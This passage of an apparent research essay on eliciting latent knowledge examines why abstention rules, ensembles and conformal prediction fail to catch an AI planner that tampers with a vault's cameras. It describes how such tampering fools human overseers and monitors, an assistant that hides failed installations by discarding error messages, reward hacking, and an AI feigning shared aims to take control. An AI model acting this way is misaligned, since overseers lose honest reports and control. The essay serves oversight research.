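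The simulator can also be too pessimistic. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error as how far an outcome's apparent value exceeds its true value, and an underestimation error as how far it falls short. If a safe diamond is worth 1 and a missing one 0, the theft with the clean video has an overestimation error of 0.998. If a loose cable causes a flicker while the diamond is safe, the underestimation error is 0.31, and the rule rejects a good plan.

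### Plans that look the same to the human

More generally, if two plans give the human the same evidence, the simulator gives the same answer with the same confidence, whatever the predictor represents about them. In the formula, the internal state *z* affects only the forecast of the video, so two plans with the same forecast must receive the same number if the human reads it the same way for both.

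Two videos are "the same evidence", even if their pixels differ, when the human thinks the likelihood of one relative to the other is the same under every explanation. A replay of last Tuesday may have slightly different shadows from tonight's live picture, but a person who doesn't know where tonight's shadows should fall will draw the same conclusion from both.

The plans must differ, because the same plan from the same starting point would give the predictor the same internal state. The result therefore matters most for opaque plans, where the human can see that two plans differ but cannot tell which one is dangerous.

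The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposed solutions, describes the simplest pair of cases. In one, the diamond is safe. In the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to show the same footage as in the first. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both cases, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second.

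Some entrants proposed using this contrast by rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. ARC replied that a reporter could earn the reward by using that state as a source of random numbers. It would pick a situation at random, using the probabilities the human assigns to each possibility, and answer as if that situation were real. After the clean video, such a reporter would say "safe" for about 998 of every 1,000 internal states. Its answers would vary, but it would be no more likely to withhold "safe" after a theft than after a safe plan.

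Extra sensors reduce the number of matching pairs without changing the result. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers adding cameras, microphones or seismographs that the main model does not have to predict, and showing their readings to the human who labels the training data. Training might then produce a better simulator, which predicts all the readings and states what a human would conclude from them. It would report doubt only about thefts that leave a suspicious reading on some instrument.

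Lang and colleagues give the same result a formal setting. They call what really happens a state sequence, *s*, and what the person sees an observation sequence, *o*. The person forms a belief *B*(*s*′ | *o*) about which sequence *s*′ took place. If *G*(*s*′) is the true value of a sequence, its apparent value is

*G*obs(*s*) = Σ*ₒ* Pr(*o* | *s*) × Σ*ₛ*′ *B*(*s*′ | *o*) *G*(*s*′).

What really happened affects the apparent value only through what the person observes, so two sequences that produce the same observations have the same apparent value.

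Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that installs two pieces of software while the user reads a log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never attempted one. The user's rating then averages over the two possibilities, so a hidden failure scores better when the user thinks hiding is less likely. In a small simulation, Lang and colleagues found that the trained assistant switched between hiding errors and installing openly at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

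A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, so the user's ratings give only an average value for those two outcomes. Even a learning system with an exact model of how the user forms beliefs could not work out a separate value for each. Lang and colleagues tested a correction for the user's limited view in four simulated settings, and it led to the truly best action in three. In the fourth, this kind of ambiguity remained. It was also present in one of the three successes, and they attributed that success to luck.

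### Faster and faster screens

The simulator's answers can switch abruptly from uncertain to confident. ARC imagines a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it, and then takes the diamond. The screen takes 1 second to go up on the first attempt, 0.5 seconds on the second, 0.25 seconds on the third, and so on. On the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second, and for the first time the whole movement falls between two frames of the video.

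The ninth and tenth thefts are nearly the same event, and the direct translator describes them in nearly the same way. The human simulator says that the diamond is gone on the first nine attempts and that it is still there on the tenth. (If the robber can't time the screen to fall between frames, the change is spread over several attempts, because each halving of the time halves the chance that a frame catches the movement.)

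According to ARC, the jump occurs because a human infers the events from the picture. Small changes in the events may produce small changes in the picture, but a tiny change in the picture can reverse the human's conclusion about the events. One proposed remedy penalises reporters whose answers jump in this way.

The series also shows that an abstention rule is good at catching thefts where the tampering is of middling quality. The simulator is confident that there was a theft when the screen rises slowly, and confident that there wasn't when the screen rises too fast to see. It is most uncertain in between, when there is perhaps a single odd frame that could be a camera fault. Its uncertainty therefore falls as the tampering improves beyond that point. An owner who tested the rule on the first nine attempts would see it block every one, but this would be no evidence that it would block the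 tenth.

### Why good calibration in training does not help

The abstention rule's guarantee depends on the reporter's calibration, but calibration on one set of cases doesn't ensure calibration on another. A human simulator can therefore pass a test of its confidence against known outcomes in its training data and still be miscalibrated on cases of complete tampering.

In training, the human always notices the weak AI's tampering, so the diamond is safe in every case where the video is clean. A reporter that gives a 99.8% probability that the diamond is safe for each clean video will look well calibrated, or even slightly too cautious. If the trainers adjusted its confidence to match the outcomes, they would move it closer to 100%.

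Suppose a stronger AI then proposes 1,000 plans. All of them lead to clean videos, and half tamper completely. The simulator still gives each plan 99.8%, but only 500 diamonds are safe. The share of clean videos that are accurate has fallen, and the training average contained no information about that change.

Research on ordinary machine-learning models supports the general point. Many methods calibrate a model after training by learning a correction on one dataset, and *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes why they struggle when later inputs come from a different distribution. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on models that classify images of the Earth's surface. One method, temperature scaling, adjusts a model's confidence using a single number, which was fitted to clean images and so included no information about clouds. For one model under severe cloud, the method barely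 changed the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy), which went from 0.400 to 0.403.

But calibration doesn't always collapse on new data. In the same tests, a different output layer, based on a Gaussian process, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. It found that improvements from training on mathematics problems carried over to two sets of other kinds of questions, although the models remained imperfectly calibrated.

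Those results are less reassuring for the vault. A cloudy image is visibly unfamiliar, so a good method can respond by lowering its confidence. Research on shifting inputs usually assumes that new kinds of input become common while the right answer for any given input stays the same. With complete tampering, the human sees the same clean video as before, but it no longer means that the diamond is safe. A method that looks for unfamiliar videos will therefore not flag it.

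The rule may also fail in the doubtful cases it is supposed to catch. The training questions that Christiano and colleagues propose leave out the cases where a person would be torn. If the simulator has seen only confident answers, nothing in its training ensures that it will reproduce human doubt, and it might report 99% for the flicker too. The flicker example favours the rule because it assumes that the simulator has learned to reproduce this doubt and so reports 69%.

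### Confident error without lying

The reporter can reach the simulator's answer without any goal of deceiving anyone, so the answer need not be a lie. Christiano and colleagues ask about facts, such as whether the camera shows what is happening in the room, rather than about what the AI is "trying" to do.

Friedl and colleagues call the simulator dishonest only because its answer differs from the agent's own best guess, regardless of intent. Whether the simulator is dishonest here depends on whose best guess counts. If the predictor and the reporter are one agent, its internal state gives theft a 99% probability while its answer is "safe", so the answer is dishonest. If the reporter is a separate agent that uses only the video and the plan, "safe" is its best guess, and it has made an honest mistake. Friedl and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted theory of what it means for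 an AI system to have beliefs, so we can't tell from their definition alone which description is right.

Lang and colleagues also define "deceptive inflation", a form of deception that does not require intent. They compare the AI system's way of choosing actions with a reference, usually the best possible way. The system shows deceptive inflation if people overestimate its results more than they would the reference's, and its results also look better to them than the reference's. In the vault, this definition fits the process that selects plans more naturally than it fits the reporter, which only answers questions about the plans it receives. Lang and colleagues distinguish their definition from those that require intent, and from the hypothetical case of an AI system that pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to take control.

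A monitor that looked inside the reporter for signs of an intention to mislead would detect no difference between a safe plan and a theft that looks the same to the human, because the simulator goes through the same steps for both. To catch the error, a check would have to compare the reporter's answer with what the predictor represents about the diamond or the camera.

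## What happens when the simulated human suspects tampering

In the example of the clean video and the flicker, the clean video reassured the human because they had put the chance of tampering at only 1%. The owner of a vault like this might well be warier, knowing that they don't understand the plan and that the AI behind it may be good enough to fool the cameras. They should be unsure about any opaque plan, however good the video looks. A human simulator that copies them faithfully would be unsure too, so the abstention rule would withhold approval.

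The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts the premise of this objection. It imagines an AI that secretly builds tiny machines, which take apart the objects in a room and replace them with fakes. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make the sound of a cracking shell and quickly produce a yolk. No sensor would reveal the trick, but ARC adds that this is a problem only if the overseer can't notice anything suspicious about the actions that build the machines. An overseer who distrusts every plan they can't follow would already find those actions suspicious.

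### A human who expects tampering

Suppose that, before watching the video, the human thinks there is a 60% chance the diamond will be safe, a 5% chance of an open theft and a 35% chance of a theft with tampering. They also expect tampering to produce a clean video nine times out of ten. These numbers are again illustrative.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of clean video | Product | Posterior after clean video |
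|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 64.4% |
| Openly stolen | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.006% |
| Stolen with tampering | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 | 35.6% |

The simulator reports about 64%, far below a 95% limit, so the rule withholds approval. If the plan does involve complete tampering, this prevents a theft. The rule can therefore catch complete tampering, but it misses it when the simulated human trusts clean footage.

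The video raises this human's estimate only slightly, from 60% to 64%. Most of the increase comes from ruling out an open theft, which alone would raise it to 0.60/0.95, or about 63%.

### How much suspicion the rule tolerates

Let *e* stand for everything the human sees: the early observations, the plan and the video. Let *r* be the odds that the diamond is gone:

*r* = Pr*ᴴ*(stolen | *e*) / Pr*ᴴ*(safe | *e*).

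The two probabilities add up to 1, so Pr*ᴴ*(safe | *e*) = 1/(1 + *r*). The rule approves the plan if this is at least *t*, which is the same as

*r* ≤ (1 − *t*)/*t*.

The odds must be at most 1 to 19 when *t* = 0.95 and at most 1 to 99 when *t* = 0.99.

A clean video almost rules out an open theft, so *r* is very nearly the odds of tampering. These odds are the product of two ratios:

*r* ≈ [Pr*ᴴ*(tampering) / Pr*ᴴ*(safe)] × [Pr*ᴴ*(clean | tampering) / Pr*ᴴ*(clean | safe)],

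where the probabilities in the first bracket are those the human holds before watching the video. For the wary human, this gives 0.583 × 0.947, or about 0.55, which is more than ten times the limit. For the trusting human in the earlier example, it gives about 0.002.

The wary human could become confident enough in two ways. They could lower their initial estimate of the chance of tampering from 35% to about 5%, while still thinking that tampering usually produces a clean video. Or they could keep the 35% estimate but believe that tampering produces a clean video less than 9% of the time. Either belief would be hard to justify about an opaque plan from a capable AI.

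### What the doubt costs

Now suppose that another opaque plan actually protects the diamond and produces the same clean video. If the human has no reason to judge the two plans differently, the simulator gives both a 64.4% chance of being safe, even if the predictor puts the chance at 99% for one and 1% for the other. A limit above 64.4% blocks both plans, and a lower one approves both.

If the wary human's estimate is right on average, about 644 of every 1,000 such plans are safe and 356 are thefts. A 95% limit blocks all 356 thefts but also all 644 safe plans, while a 60% limit lets all 1,000 through. A direct translator under the same rule could approve most of the safe plans and block most of the thefts if the predictor could distinguish them.

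According to a remark in *some hacky elk ideas*, a post on an online forum for alignment research, the sensor readings after tampering can be identical to normal ones, but the predictor can predict the tampering from signs in some of the readings that the human doesn't know to look for. General suspicion can't make up for not knowing the signs, because it applies equally to every plan the human doesn't understand.

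The human could investigate, perhaps with an experiment that another AI designs. The Alignment Research Center points out that such an experiment could itself tamper with the sensors, producing convincing evidence of a problem in a vault where nothing was wrong. Allowing only experiments simple enough for a human to understand would avoid this, but then a human experimenter would have to outwit a very powerful manipulator.

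Another approach is to treat a situation as suspicious if a short series of actions would reveal a problem. This assumes that exposing real tampering takes fewer steps than faking evidence of a problem from scratch. In ARC's counterexample, an AI that spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering leaves behind a situation that takes *N* steps to undo, which exposes the tampering. Tampering that took 200 steps therefore takes only 10 to expose. But tampering that took more than 2,100 steps takes more than 200 to expose, which is longer than it would take to carry out the simpler 200-step tampering in an untouched vault. The most thorough tampering could therefore look less suspicious than no tampering.

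### Whether the reporter learns the doubt

The discussion so far has assumed that the reporter passes the wary human's doubt on to the rule unchanged. But the reporter may never learn that doubt, because its training questions leave out the cases where people are unsure. Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's prize contest tried to use this gap to detect human simulators. They reasoned that a reporter containing a model of a human should be easy to adapt to predict other things about that human, such as their answers when they are unsure or their estimates of their own uncertainty. ARC replied that training could produce a scrambled simulator, which answers the training questions correctly but is useless for these other tasks. This reply also weakens the wary-human objection, because such a reporter can match every confident human answer without giving any usable indication of how unsure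 the human would be elsewhere.

Some of the simulators ARC describes would hide the doubt altogether. One chooses its best answer by assuming that the human will be confident enough for the question to enter the training set. In training, the weak AI's tampering was always obvious, so a confident human who saw a clean video always said "safe". So given an opaque plan and a clean video, this simulator would report close to 100%, although the actual human would say 64%.

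Christiano and colleagues describe another reporter that could emerge if training rewards quick answers. It answers that the diamond is in the room as soon as it can tell that the human is very unlikely to be very confident that the diamond is gone. This shortcut causes no errors in training, where the human is always sure whether there was a theft. But the wary human gives theft only a 36% chance, so this reporter would answer "safe", and the rule would approve the plan because the human was in doubt.

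The scoring method can also fail to make the reporter match the human's doubt. Christiano and colleagues suggest one method for coping with bad labels in which the human compares the reporter's answer with an alternative, and the reporter loses a point only if its answer is unambiguously worse. They acknowledge that this works poorly for probabilities. Even if the diamond stays in the room, it isn't clear that "10% safe" was an unambiguously worse forecast than "90% safe". A reporter that said 99% where the human would say 64% might therefore lose no points.

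Their remedy is to ask for a definite answer about each of many possible outcomes drawn from the predictor, and to estimate the probability from the share of yeses. A simulator that chose its answers at random to match the wary human's beliefs would answer "safe" in about 644 of 1,000 draws. A rule based on that share would detect the doubt, but one based on a single yes would not.

Trainers could instead include the doubtful cases and label each one with the human's stated probability. The simulator would then learn to report uncertainty about opaque plans, and the rule would block them. But the same labels would penalize a direct translator. Suppose the predictor gives a good plan a 99% chance of safety and the human gives it 64%. If the penalty is the squared difference, the translator's penalty is (0.99 − 0.64)², or about 0.12, while the simulator's is zero. Labels that make a simulator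 more cautious also make training less likely to produce an honest reporter.

Making the human warier before they label anything would remove even more of the doubtful cases from the data. Christiano and colleagues accept that their AI critic, which points out what the human may have missed, will often leave the human too unsure to give a judgment, as long as enough confident cases remain. They also think a sufficiently sophisticated AI might be able to make a human doubt anything, and they hope that methods such as structured debate between AI systems would prevent this. If those methods failed, a reporter that did copy the human's doubt could lead the rule to block every plan, even safe ones.

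### Plans that only look understandable

Even a perfect simulation of a wary human will suspect only the plans that the human knows they don't understand. A plan may look routine and still depend on something the human has never heard of, as in the attack that uses the physics of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory. The human reads the steps, finds nothing odd and concludes that they understand the plan. They might then put the chance of tampering back at 1%, and the simulator would again report 99.8% after a clean video.

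These plans are opaque too, but the human doesn't realize that they can't tell what the plans do. So an owner who decides to reject all opaque plans can't do so just by asking people which plans they understand.

Suppose the owner wants at least 95% of approved plans to be safe. Then at most 50 of every 1,000 plans that people think they understand and that lead to clean videos can be thefts. People's experience of plans written by other people might support a figure that low, but it is much weaker evidence about plans that a planner found by searching for ones that reassure people.

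The human could respond by distrusting familiar-looking plans as well. But if they think a clean video is about as likely with tampering as without it, the rule blocks any plan they initially gave more than about a 5% chance of tampering. Someone wary enough to catch the disguised attacks this way might also block a plan that only locks the door.

### Giving up opaque plans

The owner must choose between two failures. An owner who follows the rule approves complete tampering if the reporter simulates a trusting human. If the reporter instead simulates a wary human and faithfully copies that human's doubt, the owner withholds approval from nearly all opaque plans, including the good ones.

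Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that people could decide not to build systems that choose plans nobody understands. But they worry that such systems may be very effective, in which case there may be strong incentives to build them, and someone may deploy them despite everyone else's best efforts. They also mention the milder option of restricting models that humans can't understand to narrow subjects. They set it aside because they are concerned with the worst case, in which AI systems can quickly build broad, extremely useful models of the world that nobody can understand.

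Whether refusing is acceptable depends first on what the owner can do instead. Let *f* be the probability that the best plan the owner understands will keep the diamond safe. On the wary human's figures, an opaque plan with a clean video has a 64% chance of success, so refusing it is better for the diamond whenever *f* is above 64%. If a system that has taken over the cameras could do worse than lose a diamond, refusing may be better even when *f* is somewhat lower. But if the robber can defeat every defence the owner understands, *f* is close to zero and refusing almost guarantees a theft. The SmartVault example begins close to this situation, since the owner turned to an AI because they couldn't stop a skilled robber.

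Refusing is also easier to defend as a temporary measure. Christiano and colleagues describe a hope, common among people optimistic about alignment, that developers can get by for a while with weaker AI systems whose work people can break down into pieces they understand. Those systems would then help make the situation safer, perhaps by solving the alignment problem themselves. During that period, the owner would lose little by rejecting opaque plans if the plans people understood could keep the diamond safe and rivals who accepted opaque plans did not get too far ahead.

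## What different abstention rules measure, and which errors they miss

So far, the abstention rule has been a limit on the reporter's stated probability. Machine-learning researchers have developed other rules, such as comparing several copies of the model or checking whether an input resembles the training data. An owner might hope that one of these catches the complete tampering that a probability limit misses.

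Most of these methods learn from labelled cases, and in the vault example those labels are human answers. As before, *Y* is whether the diamond is safe and *E* is the human's judgment. A method that learns from *E* measures how hard *E* is to predict, which helps the owner judge *Y* only where the human is right. The simulator of the trusting human is a useful test case for these methods. It assigns "safe" a probability of 99.8% after the clean video and 69% after the flicker.

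### Limits on probability and entropy

Limits on stated probability have a long history. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) traces the idea of a classifier that may decline to answer to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*, which is less than one half. If the probability of "safe" is *p*, answering "safe" has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so it beats abstaining only when 1 − *p* < *c*. For two possible answers, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes Chow's rule in this form:

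- answer "safe" if *p* > 1 − *c*
- answer "stolen" if *p* < *c*
- otherwise abstain.

A limit of 95% corresponds to *c* = 0.05, so it suits an owner for whom a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as no answer.

Chow's rule is optimal if *p* is the true probability given the input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the optimal rule for three versions of the problem, also assuming that the designer knows the distribution of inputs and labels. A reporter that has perfectly learned human answers meets this condition for *E*. Chow's rule then gives the lowest possible loss measured against the human's answers, but it still approves the theft with the clean video.

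Some rules limit entropy instead, which for two answers is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 bit when *p* is one half and 0 when the model is certain. With only two answers, this is the same rule in other units. A 95% limit becomes a limit of 0.29 bits, the flicker scores 0.89 bits and the clean video scores 0.02. (A near-certain theft also has low entropy, so the owner must check that the answer is "safe" as well.)

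Later researchers called this approach selective classification, a term that El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced. They studied the trade-off between how often a model abstains and how often it is wrong when it does answer. For a limit *t*, the coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and the selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage = Pr(confidence ≥ *t*)

selective risk = Pr(wrong | confidence ≥ *t*).

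Because a model's stated probabilities may be badly calibrated, one can choose *t* by checking the model against labelled cases. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, did this for language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. For each possible limit, they counted how often the model disagreed with people above that limit and computed a cautious upper bound on the true rate. They started with the strictest limit and lowered it for as long as the bound stayed below a target *α*. With probability at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of labelled cases, the result satisfies

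Pr(model agrees with the human | confidence ≥ *t*) ≥ 1 − *α*.

Jung and colleagues also needed a better measure of confidence, because GPT-4's own probabilities overestimated how often people would agree with it. They showed the model five example judgments from each of five annotators, had it predict each annotator's preference, and averaged the results. On one benchmark, this cut GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. When they set a target of 90% agreement on summaries, the full method met it in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data and still judged 55.7% of the cases.

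That measure of confidence is a human simulator by design. It suits the task, because in a study of preferences the human's answer is what the researcher wants to know. For the vault, a further term is needed:

Pr(*Y* = stolen | approved) ≤ Pr(*E* ≠ safe | approved) + Pr(*E* = safe and *Y* = stolen | approved).

Jung and colleagues' method limits the first term on the right. The second term is the share of approved plans that fool the human, and no number of human labels can limit it.

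Even the bound on the first term can be weaker than it sounds. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, points out that a run counts as a success under such guarantees even if the method finds no acceptable limit and abstains on everything. If a method issues a limit with probability *F*, the chance that an issued limit breaks the target can be as high as *δ*/*F*. In one simulated setting, a standard method issued a limit in 0.4% of runs, and 69% of those limits were wrong, though its overall failure rate was below 0.3%. Balaji also warns that to certify an error rate of 5% with 90% confidence, the same method needs at least 104 labelled cases above the limit, with no errors among them.

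### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models that differ in some random detail of training, such as their starting parameters or the order of the data. The training data should settle what they answer in familiar cases, so disagreement suggests that the data did not settle the case at hand. If *K* reporters give the probabilities *p*₁, …, *pₖ*, with average *p̄*, a common measure is their standard deviation:

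*u* = √[ Σ*ₖ*(*pₖ* − *p̄*)² / (*K* − 1) ].

The rule withholds approval when *u* exceeds a limit. A stricter version also requires the lowest probability to be at least 95%. Neither version has a general guarantee, and both assume that the copies make different mistakes.

Entropy can separate two sources of doubt. The entropy of the average probability, *H*(*p̄*), equals the average of the copies' own entropies plus a remainder. The average entropy reflects doubt that every copy shares, for instance because labellers give conflicting answers to the same case, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. The remainder reflects disagreement among the copies about what the data imply, which more data could reduce.

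If five reporters all give 69% after the flicker, the total is 0.89 bits and the remainder is zero. If three give 95% and two give 30%, the average and total are unchanged, but the remainder is 0.37 bits. A rule based only on disagreement would block the second case and allow the first. So if all the reporters have accurately learned the human's doubt, the rule can miss even partial tampering unless the owner also sets a limit on their average. The rule is more likely to catch the flicker if flickers were rare in training and the copies extrapolate differently. After complete tampering, all five give about 99.8%, and both kinds of doubt nearly disappear.

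*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an action's score when an ensemble disagrees about it, and also when three simulated annotators disagree. This helps where people would interpret the goal differently. But three people who watch the same clean video will all call the diamond safe, so neither penalty would apply.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the problem into equations. Suppose each of *J* AI judges gives a score equal to the true quality plus an error, and the error has a part *c* that all judges share and a part *uⱼ* that belongs to judge *j* alone. If these parts are independent, then

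variance of the average error = Var(*c*) + Var(*uⱼ*)/*J*

expected disagreement = Var(*uⱼ*) × (*J* − 1)/*J*.

The shared error is missing from the second line. Adding judges shrinks the individual errors in the average but leaves the shared error as large as before, and measuring disagreement does not reveal it. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other calculation from the scores could recover it, because adding some amount to the true quality of each answer and subtracting the same amount from the shared error leaves every judge's score unchanged. In the vault, five confident reporters give the same numbers whether the diamond is safe or they have all learned the same human mistake, and only evidence from outside the group can distinguish the two cases.

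Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On average, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, at least about twice the baseline rate. More accurate models had more errors in common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from different companies also share confident errors, but it tested only 46 science questions, and part of the result was not statistically significant. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Copies of one reporter, trained on the same human answers, would have even more in common than models from different companies.

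### What ensembles achieved when models optimised against them

The best evidence on how ensembles hold up under optimisation comes from reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's outputs. The reward model corresponds to the reporter, and the language model that learns to score well corresponds to the planner. When the language model is optimised too far, its score keeps rising while the true quality of its outputs falls.

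In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), a large reward model stood in for the human, so its scores defined the true quality and also supplied the training labels. The researchers trained five smaller reward models on these labels, with different random seeds. They then optimised a language model of 1.4 billion parameters against the five, either by choosing the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers or by reinforcement learning. They combined the scores *R*ᵢ in three ways:

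- the mean of the *R*ᵢ
- the lowest *R*ᵢ
- the mean minus *λ* times the variance of the *R*ᵢ.

When the language model chose among many answers, quality never declined under either cautious combination, even when the researchers randomly flipped a quarter of the labels. Under the plain mean, quality declined with flipped labels. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. Reinforcement learning was harder to control, and the cautious combinations also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

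These are good results for errors that differ between copies. But random flips are not mistakes a model can learn, and the large reward model could not be wrong because it served as the ground truth.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data but often disagreed about outputs that a language model had optimised. Ensembles drawn from different original models did best. On summaries of online posts, the answers they selected beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared an original model and 85.3% for single reward models.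 A larger reward model trained on the same data judged this comparison, so it may have shared some of the same errors.

The researchers then looked for tricks that every member rewarded, and they describe five:

- A chat assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the training data, preferred or rejected, had that form.
- Summaries trained for general quality became twice as long.
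- The same summaries copied about twice as much text from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- Those summaries also left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. For example, the reward models shared the error of favouring lists, although people had not favoured them in the data. A group of reporters in the vault could share errors that don't come from the human, as well as the human's own mistakes.

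Later work has reduced the computation ensembles need and used their uncertainty more directly in training. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share most of their parameters, methods that average the parameters of several reward models, and reward models built from specialised sub-networks. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates the uncertainty of a reward from an ensemble or by prompting a language model, and uses that estimate during optimisation. These changes may improve estimates of each model's individual errors, but they don't provide outside evidence about the error the models share.

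Afrin and Shihab recently ran a test on school mathematics problems, whose answers they could check exactly. A small language model made 32 attempts at each problem, and judges selected one. Panels of five chose a correct attempt 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and overstated the quality of their choice by much less. No more elaborate way of combining the judges clearly beat the plain mean. The model was right in only 3% of its attempts, so the experiment could detect only large differences between methods.

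*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative training on old data can make reward hacking worse once a model starts learning from new experience. In its experiments, the optimiser maximises the ensemble's average score and quickly finds responses that some members overrate but others don't. Requiring every member to approve would block those responses, but not a response that all members overrate.

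### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, and makes the set large enough to contain the right one at a promised rate. It needs *n* labelled calibration cases that the model did not train on. One common version records the probability that the model gave to the labelled answer in each case. It sorts these probabilities from lowest to highest and takes number *α*(*n* + 1), rounded down, as a threshold *τ*. For a new case *x*, the set is

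*C*(*x*) = {every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least *τ*}.

The method guarantees that

Pr(label ∈ *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − *α*.

This holds for any model, however poor, as long as the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), which builds an abstention rule from such sets, defines cases as exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable.

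The owner could approve a plan only when the set contains "safe" and nothing else. Suppose there are 199 calibration cases and *α* is 5%, so *τ* is the tenth lowest probability, and suppose that this is 0.97. After the clean video, "safe" has 0.998 and "stolen" has 0.002, so the set is {safe} and the rule approves. After the flicker, neither answer reaches 0.97. The set is empty and the rule withholds approval. A threshold of 0.3 would put both answers in the set, which also blocks the plan. (With a threshold of 0.5, however, the set would contain only "safe" and the flicker would pass.)

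The promised error rate is an average over all cases, not just those the model answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a model answers *and* is wrong from the probability that it is wrong *given* that it answers, and its method is meant to guarantee the second. If a rule allows wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions and the model answers only 20% of all questions, half of its answers could be wrong.

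#### A guarantee about the label

For the vault, the most important word in the guarantee is "label". Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, studied photographs of skin conditions, for which doctors often disagree and the true diagnosis may require an invasive test. Researchers usually take the most popular diagnosis as the label. Sets calibrated in this way to cover 72% of cases fell short by about 10% on average when the researchers measured them against the full range of the doctors' opinions. Their correction closes the gap by drawing several possible labels for each photograph in proportion to those opinions. The researchers say the guarantee still applies to the experts' opinions and not to the true condition, because nobody observes the true condition. The correction works by recovering disagreement that a vote discards, so it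 can't help after complete tampering, which leaves no disagreement to recover.

A closer parallel to the vault comes from software that turns questions into database queries. Developers usually label a query correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one test database. But two queries with different meanings can return the same table, just as the video can look the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) calibrated a conformal abstention rule on such labels to guarantee that at most 10% of questions would receive a wrong answer. According to two human experts, two models actually gave wrong answers to 20.0% and 17.2% of questions.

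Liu and colleagues also tried stricter labels, which required a query to match the reference on several databases. Like adding cameras to the vault, this exposed many errors that testing on a single database had missed, but the experts still judged 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers that passed to be wrong. The stricter test also rejected many answers that the experts accepted.

#### Plans that a planner has chosen

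The other condition, exchangeability, fails once a planner chooses the new cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) describes the same problem in biomolecular design, where an algorithm uses a trained model to choose the molecules whose properties the model must then predict. Because the choice depends on the model, the new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration cases.

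Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect using recordings of a real robot arm and a fixed model that predicts what the robot's camera will show next. They drew calibration cases mostly from small movements and test cases mostly from large ones. Prediction sets that should have covered 90% of outcomes covered 55.0%.

Giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones can restore the lost coverage. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) showed that this works if one knows how much more likely each kind of input has become. In the robot experiment, coverage returned to 91.0% with the exact likelihood ratios and 90.9% with ratios learned by a simple classifier. However, the weighting reduced the effective number of calibration cases from 500 to about 73. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that a system that causes the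 shift through its own choices can calculate the ratios exactly from the probabilities it assigns to those choices.

So the guarantee can sometimes hold even when a planner causes the shift. But reweighting works only if the relation between input and outcome stays the same and every kind of input that occurs later had some chance of occurring in calibration. Complete tampering violates one of these conditions whichever input the owner uses. If the input is the video, the relation changes, because a clean video no longer means the diamond is safe. If the input is the plan, the relation may hold, but the weak AI that produced the calibration cases never tampered completely, so there are no such cases to reweight. Even perfect weights would restore coverage only of the human's answer.

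Selection can also weaken a certificate in ordinary tasks where the labels are right. Balaji calibrated limits on single attempts at mathematics problems and then applied them to the highest-scoring of 32 attempts. In three of four cases, the error among accepted answers rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the target. Recalibrating on selected attempts restored the guarantee but left almost no accepted answers in three of the four main cases.

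### Detectors of unusual inputs

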